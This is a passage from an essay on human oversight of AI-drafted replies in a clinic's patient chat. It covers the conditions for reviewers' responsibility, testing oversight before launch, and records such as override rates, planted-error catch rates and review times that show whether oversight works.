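- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to reduce the risk.

They argue that the first three conditions are enough to make a person morally responsible. A clinician who lacks one of them therefore can't oversee the chat effectively and, on this view, may not deserve the blame when the chat goes wrong. These conditions are a clearer test for Elish's crumple zone than whether the person had "enough" control.

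Of these conditions, Article 14 covers power and knowledge fairly well. It covers attention only in part, through the requirement on automation bias, and doesn't mention intentions. A clinic could build every required feature and then pay its reviewers per approved draft, which would give them a reason to approve as many as possible.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) proposes improving intentions and attention through the design of the job. People are more likely to care about oversight if the task is stimulating, they have some autonomy and they can see that their contribution matters. A job approving 30 drafts an hour would probably do badly on all three.

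The conditions are hard to check. The doctors in the simulation by Biro and colleagues could edit every draft, had medical training and presumably wanted to help their patients, yet they missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. They must have lacked either knowledge or attention, but their job description would not have shown this.

### Testing the oversight before relying on it

Green wants governments to assume that human oversight doesn't work until somebody has shown that it does, but he doesn't conclude that they should remove the human and let software decide. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to explain in writing why it suits the decision, and present evidence that staff can oversee it and that it improves their decisions. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan.

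Whether the algorithm is suitable depends on how far it can be trusted and how much discretion the decision needs. Under this approach, the clinic could largely automate answers to questions about opening hours. Therapy needs a lot of discretion, so people should do it by default, and AI should assist only where research shows it helps. If the AI is also unreliable, people should work without it.

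To test the oversight, the clinic could give the same patient questions to the AI alone, to clinicians alone, and to clinicians with the AI's drafts, then count the harmful replies from each. If clinicians do worse with the drafts than without them, the clinic should change the process before launch. Green suggests starting with experiments on laypeople because they are quick and cheap. Those experiments could help with the screen layout, but most laypeople can't recognise a drug interaction, so the clinic would soon need clinicians to test the medical review.

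The main objection is that a small clinic can't easily run an experiment, and the results may no longer hold after the vendor changes the model. A vendor could run the full test once for all its customers and repeat a shorter version after each update. Each clinic would still have to check its own staff and working conditions, because clinicians who had three minutes per draft in the vendor's test may do worse with 90 seconds.

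Public approval is also harder to arrange for a private company than for a government agency. Cambridge, Massachusetts, requires city departments to get the city council's approval before they use surveillance technology, but a private clinic has no equivalent body. The clinic could publish its test results or show them to an independent reviewer, so that the managers who want to buy the software aren't the only people judging whether it is safe.

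Regulators can also set rules for the whole system instead of just requiring a person to oversee it. American railway rules, which Crootof and colleagues offer as a model, require the designers of train control systems to allow for operators' imperfect memory and limited ability to process information. A similar rule for chat products could require the software to show a patient's medicines next to each draft. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) adds that many failures are outside the reviewer's control, and recommends that lawmakers assign responsibility according to how each arrangement works.

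### Records that show whether oversight is real

A test before launch can't show whether oversight still works a year later. For that, the company needs several kinds of record, because each can mislead by itself:

| Record | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | How often reviewers change the AI's output | It depends on the AI's error rate as well as the reviewers' care |
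| Planted-error results | The catch rate | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
| Time per case | Approvals too fast for anyone to have read the draft | A long approval may include a coffee break |
| Authority in writing | That reviewers may hold a message or stop the service | Reviewers may be afraid to use it |
| Action on findings | Whether reviews lead to changes | A change may not fix the problem |

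#### Why a low override rate proves nothing

Suppose reviewers correct 50 of 10,000 drafts, an override rate of 0.5%. If they change only drafts that are wrong, all of these situations would produce the same rate:

| Wrong drafts | Catch rate | Corrected | Wrong replies sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 50 | 0 |
| 100 | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 500 | 10% | 50 | 450 |

The low rate could mean that the AI is excellent and the reviewers are perfect, or that the AI is poor and the reviewers miss nearly everything.

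A high override rate isn't reassuring either, because reviewers may be rewording good replies or, like the judges who overrode risk scores, making decisions worse. Green notes that some European and British guidance treats decisions as solely automated if people agree with the software too often. A company could respond by setting its reviewers a quota of overrides, which they could meet by changing replies that were fine.

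The override rate becomes useful when combined with the results of planted errors. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors and correct 50 real ones, the AI probably made about 50/0.6 ≈ 83 real errors, so about 33 reached patients. This estimate works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones and the company counts corrections separately from style changes, which requires comparing the drafts with the final replies. AESIA recommends logging both the system's proposed action and the person's final one.

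The same guide restricts planted errors to test environments because planting them in a live system could lead to real mistakes. A clinic that follows the guide would test reviewers on a separate copy of the review screen with realistic cases. This is safer than adding faulty drafts to the live queue and relying on software to block them, but reviewers may read more carefully when they know it is a test, which would make the measured catch rate too high.

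#### Time, authority and action

Time records can show when a reviewer approved drafts without reading them. At 175 words a minute, a 150-word draft takes about 51 seconds to read. A reviewer who approved 200 such drafts in under ten seconds each almost certainly did not read them in full. The clinic should look at the fastest approvals as well as the average, because a few long reviews can raise the average enough to hide many instant approvals.

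The clinic should state in writing what the reviewer may do without asking a manager (hold a message, take over a chat, or switch the service off) and who decides if a manager disagrees with her. It can check whether this authority is real by finding out whether anyone has used it and what happened next. If a nurse once paused the triage chat for an hour and got a warning for the lost time, her colleagues will probably hesitate to do the same.

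Finally, the company should record each problem that reviewers report, who decided what to do about it, what changed, and whether the problem came back. Suppose the clinic's reviewers report in March, April and May that the chat doesn't ask about blood thinners, and nobody changes its instructions. If a patient is harmed in June, these reports are good evidence that the reviewers did their job and that the managers should answer for the harm.
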